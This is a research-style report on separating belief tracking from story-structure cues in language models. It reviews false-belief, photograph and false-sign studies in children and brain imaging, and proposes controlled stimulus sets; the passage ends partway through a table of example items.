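# Separating belief tracking from story structure in language models with double-dissociation stimuli

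## Why a false-belief story does not isolate belief

The false-belief task, from developmental psychology, tests whether a child can predict what another person will do when that person is wrong about the facts. Researchers now also give it to language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. A model that answers correctly may have an internal record of what the character believes. But stories about mistaken people tend to follow the same pattern (someone leaves, something changes, a surprise follows), and a model could also get the answer from that pattern.

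In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket, although the marble is in the box.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task in 1983, with children from three to nine, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith turned it into the Sally–Anne story two years later. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the reason Sally has to be mistaken to a debate about chimpanzees. If the marble were still in the basket, a child could predict where Sally will look from the marble's location alone, without thinking about Sally. Predictions based on the marble's location and on Sally's belief differ only when her belief is false. Four-year-olds tend to pass and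 younger children tend to fail, which many psychologists took as a sign that children's understanding of minds changes at about age four.

Bloom and German doubted that the false-belief task measures only the ability to reason about beliefs. The child also has to follow two characters, remember two places, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and understand that the question is where she will look, not where she should. They still thought a pass was informative, because success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding.

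A pass by a language model is weaker evidence, because its training text probably included many such stories. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for its own head. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot would also pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself.

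### What changes along with the belief

A natural control for a false-belief story is a version in which the character knows the truth. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) includes pairs of stories that differ by a single sentence. In both versions, Anne and Sally enter a kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. The false-belief version adds that Sally leaves the kitchen before the move, which changes the right answer to "Where will Sally look for the milk?" from the pantry to the fridge. Even this one-sentence difference changes several things at once, and pairs of longer stories usually differ in more ways.

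The plainest of these is the character's absence. A system could solve both kitchen stories with the rule "if the person in the question has left, give the object's location at that moment; otherwise give its location now". *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on Hi-ToM, a set of synthetic stories with nested questions such as what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks. The rule gives the object's location when the outermost character left and ignores everybody else in the chain. It scored 95% overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions. On those questions it is plainly a shortcut, because it ignores most of the characters whose beliefs are involved. It is much harder to classify on a simple question about Sally, because she does think the milk is where it was when she left.

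An unseen event is a slightly different cue from a character's absence, since a character can miss something while asleep in the same room. Suppose a system detects that somebody missed a change and reports the earlier state, no matter whom the question is about. It will answer correctly about Sally, who missed the change, but incorrectly about Anne, who saw it. A test that asks only about the person who missed the change cannot expose this error.

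Negation often marks the answer too. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use items in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The question is what colour Carol thinks the cup is. A strength of their design is that it randomises which painter acts last, but in this template the word "not" still sits next to the painter whose colour is wrong, so a system could answer correctly by discarding that colour. In the other common form of the task, a character reads a misleading label, such as "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. These stories often include a sentence denying that there is any chocolate in the bag, which makes the denied item the right answer.

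A model can also use the order in which the story mentions the places. In the Sally–Anne story the correct place comes first and the wrong one last, so "name the first container" gives the right answer. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) controls for this with 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying which place comes first and which comes last, and mentioning both equally often. GPT-3, a language model of that period, chose the right place 74.5% of the time, against 82.7% for the people who passed the attention checks. Its answers were affected by whether the character had seen the move, so order of mention was not the whole explanation, but the model did lean towards the object's original place when that place came first. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) applies the same passages to 41 open-weight models.

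Results from small models show how misleading an uncontrolled score can be. Steele and colleagues report that one model with three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) reached 87% on the Carol items, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether Carol saw the first painter or the last. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model of the same size scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, which it could simply copy. When the text mentioned two colours, it scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between them.

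The surprise at the end of the story is perhaps the hardest cue to remove. Wimmer and Perner described the transfer as a surprise in their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces. A system that detected that the marble was not where it ought to be, and answered with where it ought to be, would choose the basket without representing Sally at all. General knowledge is enough in an example from Hu and colleagues, in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Anne will look in the kitchen, which is also where forks usually are. Hu and colleagues also point out that words such as "yet" and "confusingly" in these stories signal to the reader that something is amiss.

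Even the wording of the question can help a model answer a false-belief story correctly. Trott and colleagues ended some passages with "Sean thinks the book is in the" and others with "Sean goes to get the book from the". After "thinks", GPT-3 leaned towards the original location, which is the right answer only if Sean is mistaken. This may reflect English usage, since people seldom write that someone thinks something when everyone agrees on it.

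These cues become more useful when a test contains only false beliefs. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, noted that one influential early test set for language models had this flaw. They added stories in which the label was accurate, and altered others so that the character could know the truth, for example by making the popcorn bag transparent. The 2023 models were less accurate on the altered stories, where they tended to keep attributing a false belief. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tests newer models that write out their reasoning first, and reports complete failures on only two kinds of alteration. In one of these failures, the model called the altered item a "classic false belief task". The paper does not take this as evidence of a memorised pattern, and suggests instead that the altered scene is hard to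 picture from text. An experiment cited by Hu and colleagues gives this objection some support, because people also did worse on altered items, though the models' scores fell further.

### Belief tracking, story structure and three variables

Belief tracking means recording what a particular agent takes to be true, separately from what is true. Story structure means the events of a text, their order and causes, who is present, and how far the outcome departs from what was expected. Some story structure is legitimate evidence about belief, since anyone who tracks Sally's belief has to notice that she left. Stripping out every cue would remove that evidence, so a better aim is to find texts in which the cues and the belief vary independently. A story can also require a reader to track who or what was where without involving any minds. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) includes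 matched stories in which inanimate objects replace the people.

Belief itself also involves several variables. The claim that a model "represents Sally's false belief" could mean that the model represents whose belief it is (Sally's), what she believes (that the marble is in the basket), or that her belief is divergent, meaning that its content differs from the facts given in the text.

With two hiding places, the content of the belief and its divergence are easy to confuse. In the kitchen stories the milk always ends up in the pantry. Every belief that it is in the fridge is therefore false, and every belief that it is in the pantry is true. If a researcher finds something inside a model that separates the two kinds of story, it could equally well stand for "fridge" or for "mistaken". The way out is to vary the facts as well:

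| Where the milk is | Where Sally thinks it is | Divergent belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry | Pantry | No |
| Pantry | Fridge | Yes |
| Fridge | Pantry | Yes |
| Fridge | Fridge | No |

Across all four rows, what Sally believes does not predict whether she is mistaken. The stimuli also need to control for who holds the belief. If Sally is the only character who could be wrong, a record that somebody thinks the milk is in the fridge can't be distinguished from a record that Sally thinks so. Adding a second character with a different belief makes it possible to tell the two apart.

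### Looking inside the model

Answers alone may never show what a model uses to produce them, so researchers also examine its internal workings. A language model splits a text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of layers, then predicts the next word. The numbers it computes are called activations. They change with every text, while the model's weights, which it learned in training, stay the same.

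A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some variable from a model's activations. The researcher runs many texts through the model, labels each one (say, "Sally thinks fridge" or "Sally thinks pantry"), and fits the classifier on some of them. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are fitted, and chooses a label by whether the sum is above zero. If the probe also works on texts it was not fitted on, the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but the model may not use that information. And if Sally leaves the room in every "fridge" text, the probe may have learned to detect her departure rather than her belief.

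Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part of its activations. The researcher switches off chosen units (single numbers in the activations) or a chosen direction (a weighted combination of them) and measures which abilities get worse. To remove a direction u of length one, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with h − (h·u)u, which leaves everything else in the activations unchanged. If accuracy on belief questions drops, the model needed what was removed. That could be a record of beliefs or something as general as memory for earlier sentences, so the experiment needs other tasks for comparison.

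An interchange intervention copies part of the activations from one text into the processing of another. In an example from Steele and colleagues, a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and, when asked what she thinks, answers "blue". They then take a second text in which the colour is red and copy only one small slice of its activations into the first run at the point of answering. The answer changes to "red". In their experiment, a randomly chosen slice of the same size had no such effect. This comparison, called the random floor, shows that the effect depends on which slice is copied. The swap locates the colour but does not yet connect the slice with belief, because a slice that held only "the colour to report" would change the answer in the same way.

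### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when studying brain injuries. The patient H.M. lost the ability to form lasting new memories after surgeons removed part of both temporal lobes in 1953, but he could still repeat a short string of digits. That result alone could mean that lasting memories are harder to form, so any damage affects them first. Another patient, K.F., had an injury in a different part of the brain and showed the reverse pattern. He could repeat only a digit or two but learned lists of words normally over repeated trials. Together the cases form a double dissociation, in which one injury affects task A but not task B, and another affects B but not A. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, although this inference has limits.

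Developmental psychologists also faced the difficulty problem. According to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, they needed a control task that was as demanding as the false-belief story but did not involve other people's thoughts, and one of them devised a story about an outdated photograph.

In a language model, an ablation or a swap takes the place of a brain injury, and the researcher can repeat it on as many texts as needed. A double dissociation would require two interventions. One would disrupt the model's answers about what Anna believes, including when a single sentence states her belief without a story, but leave intact its grasp of surprising events in which nobody is mistaken. The other would disrupt that grasp but leave the answers about belief intact. The question is which results, across which sets of texts, would show that a model represents the belief and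 not the story around it.

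## Experiments on people that separate mental content from story structure

Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the preschooler's problem with the false belief task*, kept the events of a false-belief story but replaced the mistaken person with a photograph. (She published the task a year later as Deborah Zaitchik, and psychologists know it by that name.) Some psychologists then thought that three-year-olds fail the Sally–Anne story because they do not understand what beliefs are. If so, the same children should pass an equally demanding story about a photograph.

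In one of the puppet shows, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on the bed and photographs her there. Ernie then moves her to the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the print with its back to the child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" The correct answer is the bed. In the matching belief story, Walter leaves his marbles on his bed and goes to wash his hands. His mother puts them in the toybox, and the child has to say where Walter thinks they are. Texts with the same structure as the photograph story are called outdated-representation items. In these, a photograph, sign or timetable, rather than a person, misrepresents the current situation.

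The photograph story was no easier than the belief story. One possible reason was that the belief story came with a helping question ("Does Walter know where his marbles are now?"), so Zaitchik-Samet added helping questions to the photograph story too. She asked where the object was now and where it had been when the puppet took the picture. All 26 four-year-olds whose scores she analysed answered both correctly, so they remembered both places, but they still did worse on the photograph story than on the belief story.

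She also designed a control that involved no representation. The child puts a toy into a tube and pulls out a rod, and the toy drops into a hidden compartment. A second toy goes into the tube, but the rod stays in, so the toy stays at the top. As with the camera, a mechanism acts on the first object and not on the second, and the child has to keep the two apart. Children found this much easier than working out who was in a photograph. A final experiment asked about the belief or the picture before anything had changed, when the answer was obvious, and again afterwards. Asking the early question did not improve children's later answers.

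| Experiment | Children | Belief correct | Photograph correct | Tube correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 14 three-year-olds | 54% | 46% | – |
| First version | 18 four-year-olds | 89% | 67% | – |
| Helping questions in both stories | 26 four-year-olds | 94% | 72% | – |
| Photograph against tube | 16 three-year-olds | – | 25% | 70% |
| Photograph against tube | 16 four- and five-year-olds | – | 63% | 100% |
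| Question before and after the change | 18 three-year-olds | 30% | 19% | – |
| Question before and after the change | 20 four-year-olds | 80% | 55% | – |

The tube results rule out a general inability to follow a sequence in which different things happen to two objects. The remaining difficulty is with representations that conflict with the world, whether or not they are mental.

Zaitchik-Samet's discussion includes an argument that applies well beyond children. A child might think of the mind as a bucket that collects copies of whatever happens in front of it. Sally's bucket holds "marble in basket" and nothing about the box, so this child correctly predicts that Sally will look in the basket. The child only needs to remember who was where and when, and doesn't need to understand that minds interpret what they see. This is a thin form of belief tracking, but the same rule solves the photograph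 story, because a photograph is also a copy of one moment.

Children may score equally well on the two tasks without solving them in the same way. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, gave matched versions of the tasks to three- and four-year-olds and again found them equally hard on average, but children's scores on one were not substantially correlated with their scores on the other. Drawing children's attention to the back of the photograph improved their answers, while drawing attention to the mistaken person did not. Perner and colleagues concluded that the photograph question confuses children about whether it refers to the scene in the picture or the one in front of them.

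### Autistic children and the false sign

The photograph task became famous through results from autistic children. Susan Leekam and Josef Perner in 1991, and Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss in 1992, compared these children's understanding of beliefs and pictures. According to Leslie and Thaiss's abstract, reproduced on PsychTable, the autistic children did very poorly on belief and scored at or near ceiling on pictures. Typically developing four-year-olds had done better on belief than on pictures.

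These results are a double dissociation between groups of children. Photograph stories are not simply easier, because the four-year-olds did not find them easier. The autistic children passed the photograph story, which also requires keeping track of the objects and setting aside the present location, so neither demand can explain why they failed the belief story. Many researchers concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for thinking about minds, and that autism impairs it.

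Bert's outdated photograph still accurately shows where Rubber Duckie was when he took it, whereas Walter is wrong about where his marbles are now. The belief story therefore has two things that the photograph story lacks, a mind and an error about the present. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes a task that Perner and others designed to separate these two differences. A signpost points to the playground, where an ice cream van is parked. The van then drives to the church, and participants are asked where the signpost shows that the van is. The signpost is no more mental than a photograph, but it misrepresents the present, as Walter's belief does.

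Children's results on the false-sign task resembled their results on the false-belief task. Scores on the two tasks correlated strongly, even after researchers controlled for age and photograph-task scores. Training three- to five-year-olds on either task could also improve their performance on the other, whereas training did not transfer between the photograph and false-belief tasks. Ten-year-old autistic children did as badly on a similar task with a misleading signal as on the false-belief task.

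Sign stories use complicated language, which might itself be difficult for autistic children, so Leekam and her collaborators also made versions that need almost no words. In the belief version, a woman sees which of two boxes holds an object, and somebody swaps the boxes while she is out. She returns and marks the box she thinks is right. In the sign version, an electric arrow turns towards the correct box and stays fixed while the boxes change places. Autistic children with a verbal age of four to ten failed both versions, as did typically developing children aged three to five. Typically developing children aged five to seven usually passed both. The autistic children did well on separate tests of working memory and of holding back an obvious answer. Leekam concludes that their difficulty is with representations in general.

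That conclusion undermines much of what the photograph results seemed to show, because autistic children fail the non-mental control once it contains a real error. But in both wordless tasks, the object is always in the box that the woman or the arrow does not indicate, so a child who cannot work through the swap will fail both for a reason that has little to do with misrepresentation.

In *Pretending and believing*, Leslie (1994) defended the specialised mechanism on other grounds. An outdated photograph represents only a past situation. If someone wrongly takes it to show the present, the photograph stays the same, but there is now an agent who believes something about it. For Leslie, understanding a belief means representing four things together: an agent, an attitude such as believing or pretending, a real situation, and a description that the agent takes to be true of that situation.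 Understanding a photograph or a signpost does not require representing an agent or an attitude. But a signpost may still lead a reader to think about someone's mind, since a person put it up to tell people something, and the reader may answer questions about it by considering what that person meant.

### Belief and photograph stories in the brain scanner

Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used the photograph control with adults in 2003, in a study using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) reproduces a pair of their stories. In the belief story, John tells Emily that he owns a Porsche. He owns a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. The question is what she thinks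 when she sees his car. In the photograph story, a camera captures an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film develops. The question is where the apple is in the picture.

Saxe and Kanwisher also used stories that required inferring a hidden mechanical cause, to test whether any inference would activate the same brain regions, and physical descriptions of people, to test whether the mere presence of a person would. They included stories about desires because these involve a mental state without requiring anyone to be mistaken. The temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain, responded more to stories about mental states than to physical descriptions of people, and it responded no more to those descriptions than to descriptions of objects. It did not respond in the same way to stories about outdated photographs.

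With these controls, inference, people or outdated information is not a good explanation of the result on its own. But the stories in a pair still differ a good deal. Emily's story has two people, one who "told" and one who "believed", while the apple story has none. Markus Aichhorn and colleagues later wrote more closely matched pairs. In one story Julia sees the ice cream van go to the lake but doesn't see it turn toward the town hall, and in the other she photographs the van before it moves. Both stories include Julia, but one question is about where she will look and the other is about what the picture shows.

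Difficulty is probably not the explanation in adults. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020) gave 24 students 12 belief stories and 12 photograph stories and found no reliable difference in accuracy or speed. Comparing the two kinds of story has become a routine way to locate the brain regions a person uses to think about mental states before the main experiment. Schurz and colleagues pooled 25 false-belief imaging studies, 15 of which used this comparison. More recently, *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* describes using 20 trials of each kind per person and averaging the comparison with a second one, between stories of emotional and physical pain. Adding a comparison without photographs is sensible because it reduces the influence of any quirk in the photograph items.

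In 2006, Perner, Aichhorn and others scanned people's brains while they read stories about false signs. In one story, children at play turn the sign for a monastery so that it points to a golf course, and the reader has to say where the monastery is according to the sign. Schurz and colleagues report that the left temporo-parietal junction responded as strongly to false signs as to false beliefs, and less to photographs. The right temporo-parietal junction responded differently to signs and beliefs. Perner's group inferred that the left one processes a difference between two perspectives on the same state of affairs, whether the perspective belongs to a person or to a sign.

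Defenders of a belief-specific region can therefore reply mainly by pointing to the right temporo-parietal junction. Other experiments support them. One found that this region responded more to statements about a person's thoughts than to statements about appearance or bodily sensations, and another found that it responded more to thoughts than to emotions and perceptions. Schurz and colleagues also compared the 25 false-belief studies (419 participants in total) with 14 studies of visual perspective taking, in which people judge how a scene looks from another position. Brain activity for the two kinds of task overlapped in the left temporo-parietal junction but not the right.

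This meta-analysis is fairly coarse evidence. It uses the peak locations each study published and spreads each peak over a wide area (the smoothing kernel is 20 millimetres wide at half its height), so two neighbouring regions can easily look like one. It also compares different people doing different tasks. The false-sign experiment is more direct evidence because the same participants received belief, sign and photograph stories, and its results count against treating the left temporo-parietal junction as specific to minds.

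### Separating minds from connected text

The photograph control does not rule out a broader explanation. Motives and plans link the events in stories about people, and a reader has to connect each sentence with the last. The regions that respond to mental-state stories may do this connecting.

Paul Fletcher and colleagues tried to separate mental content from story structure in 1995. Six volunteers read three kinds of passage while a positron emission tomography scanner measured blood flow in their brains. Understanding the first kind required working out what a character thought, the second described physical events, and the third consisted of unlinked sentences. According to Schurz and colleagues, readers of the mental stories silently explained a character's action, which usually depended on a false belief. Mental and physical stories both raised blood flow in the temporal poles, the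 left superior temporal gyrus and the posterior cingulate cortex, compared with unlinked sentences. Only mental stories activated part of the left medial frontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. They also raised activity in the posterior cingulate more than physical stories did.

Comparing stories with unlinked sentences shows the effect of connected text, and comparing mental stories with physical ones shows the effect of adding minds. But mental stories may also require more connecting, because their key link is usually unstated. Evelyn Ferstl and Yves von Cramon tested this possibility in 2002 using pairs of sentences, which contain hardly any story. Nine participants listened to pairs that either belonged together or did not. In the first part, the pairs were about inanimate things, and participants judged whether there was a logical connection. In the second part,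 the pairs mentioned people, and participants had to think about their motives and feelings.

The medial frontal cortex was active in three of the four conditions. It responded to sentences about people whether or not the sentences belonged together, but to sentences about inanimate things only when they did. Finding a connection was enough to activate it even when the sentences didn't involve minds, which makes Fletcher's medial frontal result weak evidence for anything specific to mental states. The experiment has its own confound, since the order of the two parts was fixed and the instructions changed along with the content. That matters less for the main result, which comes from the inanimate pairs, because participants saw those before they were told to think about minds.

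In 2011, Raymond Mar pooled earlier studies in three groups: mental-state tasks that used stories, mental-state tasks that did not, and studies of narrative comprehension. Separating the storyless tasks was important because story-based tasks could overlap with narrative comprehension merely by using stories. He found a set of regions common to all three groups, including the medial frontal cortex and parts of the temporo-parietal junction. The storyless tasks show that activity in these regions does not depend on stories. The overlap with narrative comprehension is harder to interpret, because most narratives involve characters with thoughts.

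Mar also found that story-based tasks activated a higher part of the temporo-parietal junction than tasks without stories. Arora, Schurz and Perner (2017), in *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT*, doubted that stories were the reason, because visual perspective taking uses no stories but still activates the upper part of the junction on the left. A better explanation is that false-belief stories and visual perspective tasks both involve a difference between perspectives.

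Expository texts, which explain facts and have no characters, offer a cleaner test. In a 2020 study, Nir Jacoby and Evelina Fedorenko located the mental-state regions in each participant, then compared responses to connected expository texts with responses to lists of unconnected sentences. The medial frontal regions responded slightly but reliably more to the connected texts, and the temporo-parietal regions did not. The frontal result agrees with Ferstl and von Cramon's, and the temporo-parietal result is good evidence that connecting sentences does not explain the temporo-parietal response to beliefs.

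Research on science texts seems to show the opposite. According to *Comprehension through explanation*, reading them engages the whole "mentalizing network" except its upper medial frontal part, even when the topic is cell division. *Comprehending expository texts* likewise reports activity in the posterior cingulate, the precuneus and the left angular gyrus, which lies in the same part of the brain as the temporo-parietal junction. The disagreement probably comes largely from how researchers decide that two activations are in the same place. The angular gyrus is large, and activity in it need not involve the patch that responds to beliefs. Jacoby and Fedorenko looked at that patch in each person, which suits the question better, though their result does not rule out an effect of connected text nearby.

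Some experiments use no text. Abu-Akel and colleagues had 24 students play rock, paper, scissors against four supposed opponents: a human expert, a human following a script, an intelligent program and a program following a script. A computer actually chose every move at random, so only the players' ideas about the opponent changed. Playing an opponent who seemed to be thinking, human or not, activated the temporo-parietal junction on both sides, along with the precuneus and other regions associated with mental states. Thinking about a strategic opponent may also make people concentrate harder, although the players won equally often in all four conditions. None of the opponents had to be mistaken about anything, so the game tests mental content in general and not divergent beliefs.

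Vanlangendonck, Willems and Hagoort (2018), in *Taking common ground into account*, varied what another person could see. Twenty speakers described objects to a listener whose view was partly blocked. If the speaker saw three glasses and the listener saw only the larger two, the speaker had to call the middle-sized one "the small glass". The two people's views did not differ in a way that mattered in either of two control conditions. One control called for exactly the same words, and the other showed the speaker the same number of relevant objects. The medial frontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction were more active when the views did differ. Matching both the words and the objects is a stronger control than most story experiments have, but speakers still had to ignore an object they could see when the views differed.

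### Does the temporo-parietal junction respond to surprise?

A flash in an unexpected place draws a person's attention and activates a region at or near the right temporo-parietal junction. False-belief stories depend on a change that somebody did not expect, so the region's response to them might reflect surprise rather than belief tracking. *Interpretation of Social Interactions*, in which people watched films of unusual interactions, also gives unexpected behaviour as an alternative explanation of its results.

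Part of the dispute is whether attention and mental-state reasoning use the same brain region. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) suspected that an earlier study had found a single shared region because its images were blurry. They scanned the same people on both kinds of task at higher resolution and found distinct neighbouring regions. A later meta-analysis, described in *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, divides the right temporo-parietal junction differently. The front part may serve both abilities, while the back part seems to respond only to mental-state tasks, especially false-belief tasks.

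The belief region could still respond to surprise despite the separate locations, and Liane Young, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe tested this directly in 2010. They located the relevant regions in each participant using belief and photograph stories, then presented new stories that described either a mental state or a physical one, each either expected or unexpected. Because the two factors varied independently, they could measure the effect of surprise separately from that of mental content. The temporo-parietal junction on both sides and the precuneus responded more to mental stories than to physical ones, but no more to unexpected stories than to expected ones.

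The unexpected physical stories are close to the unexpected-event stories that work on language models needs, in which something surprising happens but no character holds a divergent belief. They make it hard to attribute the region's response to the reader's surprise. In the Sally–Anne story, however, the reader has known all along that the marble is in the box, but Sally will be surprised. Some imaging studies even use questions about a character's surprise to ask about belief. In one item that Schurz and colleagues quote, Thomas believes that a chocolate pudding contains a lot of sugar, the pudding does not taste sweet, and the question is whether this would surprise him. A control for the reader's surprise cannot separate belief from a character's surprise, because a character is surprised only if they expected something else.

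Another proposal is that both camps have described the same operation. *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control* calls it contextual updating, in which the region revises an internal model when relevant new information arrives. The model could be about where to attend, what to do next or what another person thinks. Young and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this proposal, since unexpected facts should require more revision than expected ones. A version in which mental states involve more updating would be very hard to refute.

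fMRI also shows only that activity in a region accompanies a task, not that the task depends on it. Evidence from injury and stimulation is scarcer. Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, studied two patients whose shared damage lay almost entirely in the back part of the left temporo-parietal junction. Neither took another person's belief into account unless instructed to say what that person thought or would do. The deficit would be invisible in a test that always asks about belief outright, as most false-belief tests do.

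*Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy* (Davis, Kana and Szaflarski, 2025) reviews operations in which surgeons stimulated the brains of 27 awake patients while removing tumours on the right side. Stimulating the temporo-parietal junction made patients choose the wrong mental state for photographs of people's eyes but did not affect their language, spatial abilities or memory for facts. Stimulating several other places, including parts of the frontal cortex, had a similar effect. The evidence is causal and the task involves no story, but reading an expression in someone's eyes does not require tracking a false belief.

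### Using the controls with language models

Researchers have already used the belief and photograph stories to choose which units to switch off in language models. The stories are convenient because researchers have debated the comparison between them for two decades. But they are also on the internet, where models may have seen them in training, so new stories with the same design would be safer.

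The order of difficulty may not be the same for language models. A child answering the photograph question can see Rubber Duckie in the bathtub and has to set that aside. A language model has only sentences, and the phrase "in the picture" may be enough for it to answer with the earlier location. To keep difficulty out of the comparison, researchers need to match the two sets by the model's own accuracy rather than by how hard children or adults find them.

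The bucket argument is a bigger problem. A rule that reports how things stood when the person, camera or signpost last registered them gives the right answer in all three kinds of story, so high scores on all three would fit a general record of earlier states as well as a record of beliefs. The false sign is an especially useful control because, like a false belief and unlike a photograph, it is wrong about the present. With only photographs as controls, a researcher could call something belief-specific when it applies to any representation that is wrong about the present.

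Most of the imaging results also don't show whether a region represents the content of a belief. A region could be more active for Emily's story than for the apple's without holding any information about Porsches. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, came closer to measuring content by analysing the pattern of activity across a region. Their stories described someone attending to an object either deliberately or because it had caught the person's eye, and patterns in the left temporo-parietal junction distinguished the two. Likewise, finding a group of units in a language model that is more active for belief stories only suggests where to look for content. To connect the group with what Emily thinks, a researcher would have to show that its activity changes when she believes the car is a Ford, and that altering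 this activity changes the model's answer about Emily but not its answer about John.

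## How to build the stimulus sets

The belief and photograph stories from the brain-scanning experiments differ in many ways besides whether anyone is mistaken. A cleaner set starts from a single event and changes as little as possible around it. In the examples below, someone moves a phone from a drawer to a bag. The examples were written for this report, and nobody has tested them on people or models yet. Most stop just before the last word, so a researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to "drawer" and "bag".

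### Changing the belief but not the events

A fixed-story pair is two texts with the same events in the same order that differ only in what a character believes. One way to write such a pair is to give two characters opposite beliefs in the first text and swap those beliefs in the second.

| Text | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lena, Ravi and Marco share an office. In the morning the phone is in the drawer. At noon Marco moves the phone to the bag. Lena thinks the phone is in the drawer. Ravi thinks the phone is in the bag. Lena goes to get the phone from the | drawer |
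| Lena, Ravi and Marco share an office. In the morning the phone is in the drawer. At noon Marco moves the phone to the bag. Lena thinks the phone is in the bag. Ravi thinks the phone is in the drawer. Lena goes to get the phone from the | bag |

The two texts contain the same words. Each has one person who is right and one who is mistaken, so a model that only detected that someone was mistaken would treat them alike. In both, however, the last place mentioned is the wrong answer, so half the items should put Ravi's belief before Lena's. Marco should also move the phone from the bag to the drawer in half the items, so that neither place is correct more often than the other. These two changes turn the pair into eight texts.

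These items are weak because they state the belief, so a model only has to find the sentence with Lena's name in it. A derived belief, which the reader has to infer from what the character could perceive, is a harder test. The usual way to vary it is to change whether the character saw the crucial event. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) print such a pair from BigToM, a test set discussed below. A coworker swaps the oat milk in a barista's pitcher for almond milk, and the barista, Noor, either sees the swap or does not. The phone version would end "Lena sees Marco move the phone" or "Lena does not see Marco move the phone".

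This doesn't quite keep the story fixed, because seeing is an event. Lena sees something in one text and not in the other, and only one text contains the word "not". A probe that separated the two texts could be detecting either difference.

The fix is to add an event unrelated to the phone and also vary whether Lena perceives it. All four texts below begin "The bag is next to the drawer. Lena puts the phone in the drawer and shuts the drawer." They end "Later Lena goes to get the phone from the".

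| Middle of the text | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lena is watching when Marco moves the phone to the bag and zips the bag. Lena is asleep when Marco waters the plant. | bag |
| Lena is asleep when Marco moves the phone to the bag and zips the bag. Lena is watching when Marco waters the plant. | drawer |
| Lena is watching when Marco moves the phone to the bag and zips the bag. Lena is watching when Marco waters the plant. | bag |
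| Lena is asleep when Marco moves the phone to the bag and zips the bag. Lena is asleep when Marco waters the plant. | drawer |

In the top two rows, Lena watches one event and sleeps through the other. The two texts contain the same words, adjacent word pairs and three-word sequences, and differ only in which event she watches.

With all four texts, a researcher can measure the effect of each perception. Let L = log P(bag) − log P(drawer), where P is the probability the model gives to the next word. The effect of seeing the move is the average L when Lena watches it minus the average L when she sleeps through it, and the effect of seeing the watering is calculated the same way. A model that tracks Lena's belief about the phone should show a large effect of seeing the move and almost none of seeing the watering. If the word "asleep" just pushes the model towards "drawer", the two effects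 will be similar. Half the items should put the watering first, because otherwise "bag" is right in the top two rows whenever "watching" comes before "asleep".

Even here, Lena thinks the phone is in the bag only when she has seen it go there, so she always has the belief when she has seen the move and never otherwise. A study therefore also needs the pairs with exchanged beliefs, which separate the two because they don't mention what Lena saw.

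### Taking the story away

Storyless belief items convey a belief without a sequence of events. A text can be more or less storyless, and each step away from a story also removes something readers normally use to understand a belief.

| Form | Text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Static scene | The phone is in the bag. The label on the drawer reads "phone". The label on the bag reads "cables". Lena has only the labels to go by. Lena thinks the phone is in the | Movement, absence and any change in the facts |
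| Report sentences | The phone is in the bag. Lena thinks the phone is in the drawer. Ravi thinks the phone is in the bag. Lena will look in the | Any reason for the belief |
| Notes | Phone: bag. Phone according to Lena: drawer. Phone according to Ravi: bag. Lena will look in the | The verb "thinks" |

The answer is "drawer" in all three, but only the static scene requires an inference. Swapping its two labels makes Lena right without adding a word. The static scene's drawback is that one label misrepresents the present but is not a mental state.

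Report sentences, which Steele and colleagues use with colours, leave nothing to infer. Notes such as "According to Lena" are even weaker evidence about belief, because they report what Lena says, which may not be what she thinks. The same wording can also introduce information from a timetable, which has no beliefs.

A table entry removes the sentences as well. Suppose the model reads that the phone is in the bag, followed by this:

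| Person | Believes the phone is in |
|---|---|
| Lena | drawer |
| Ravi | bag |

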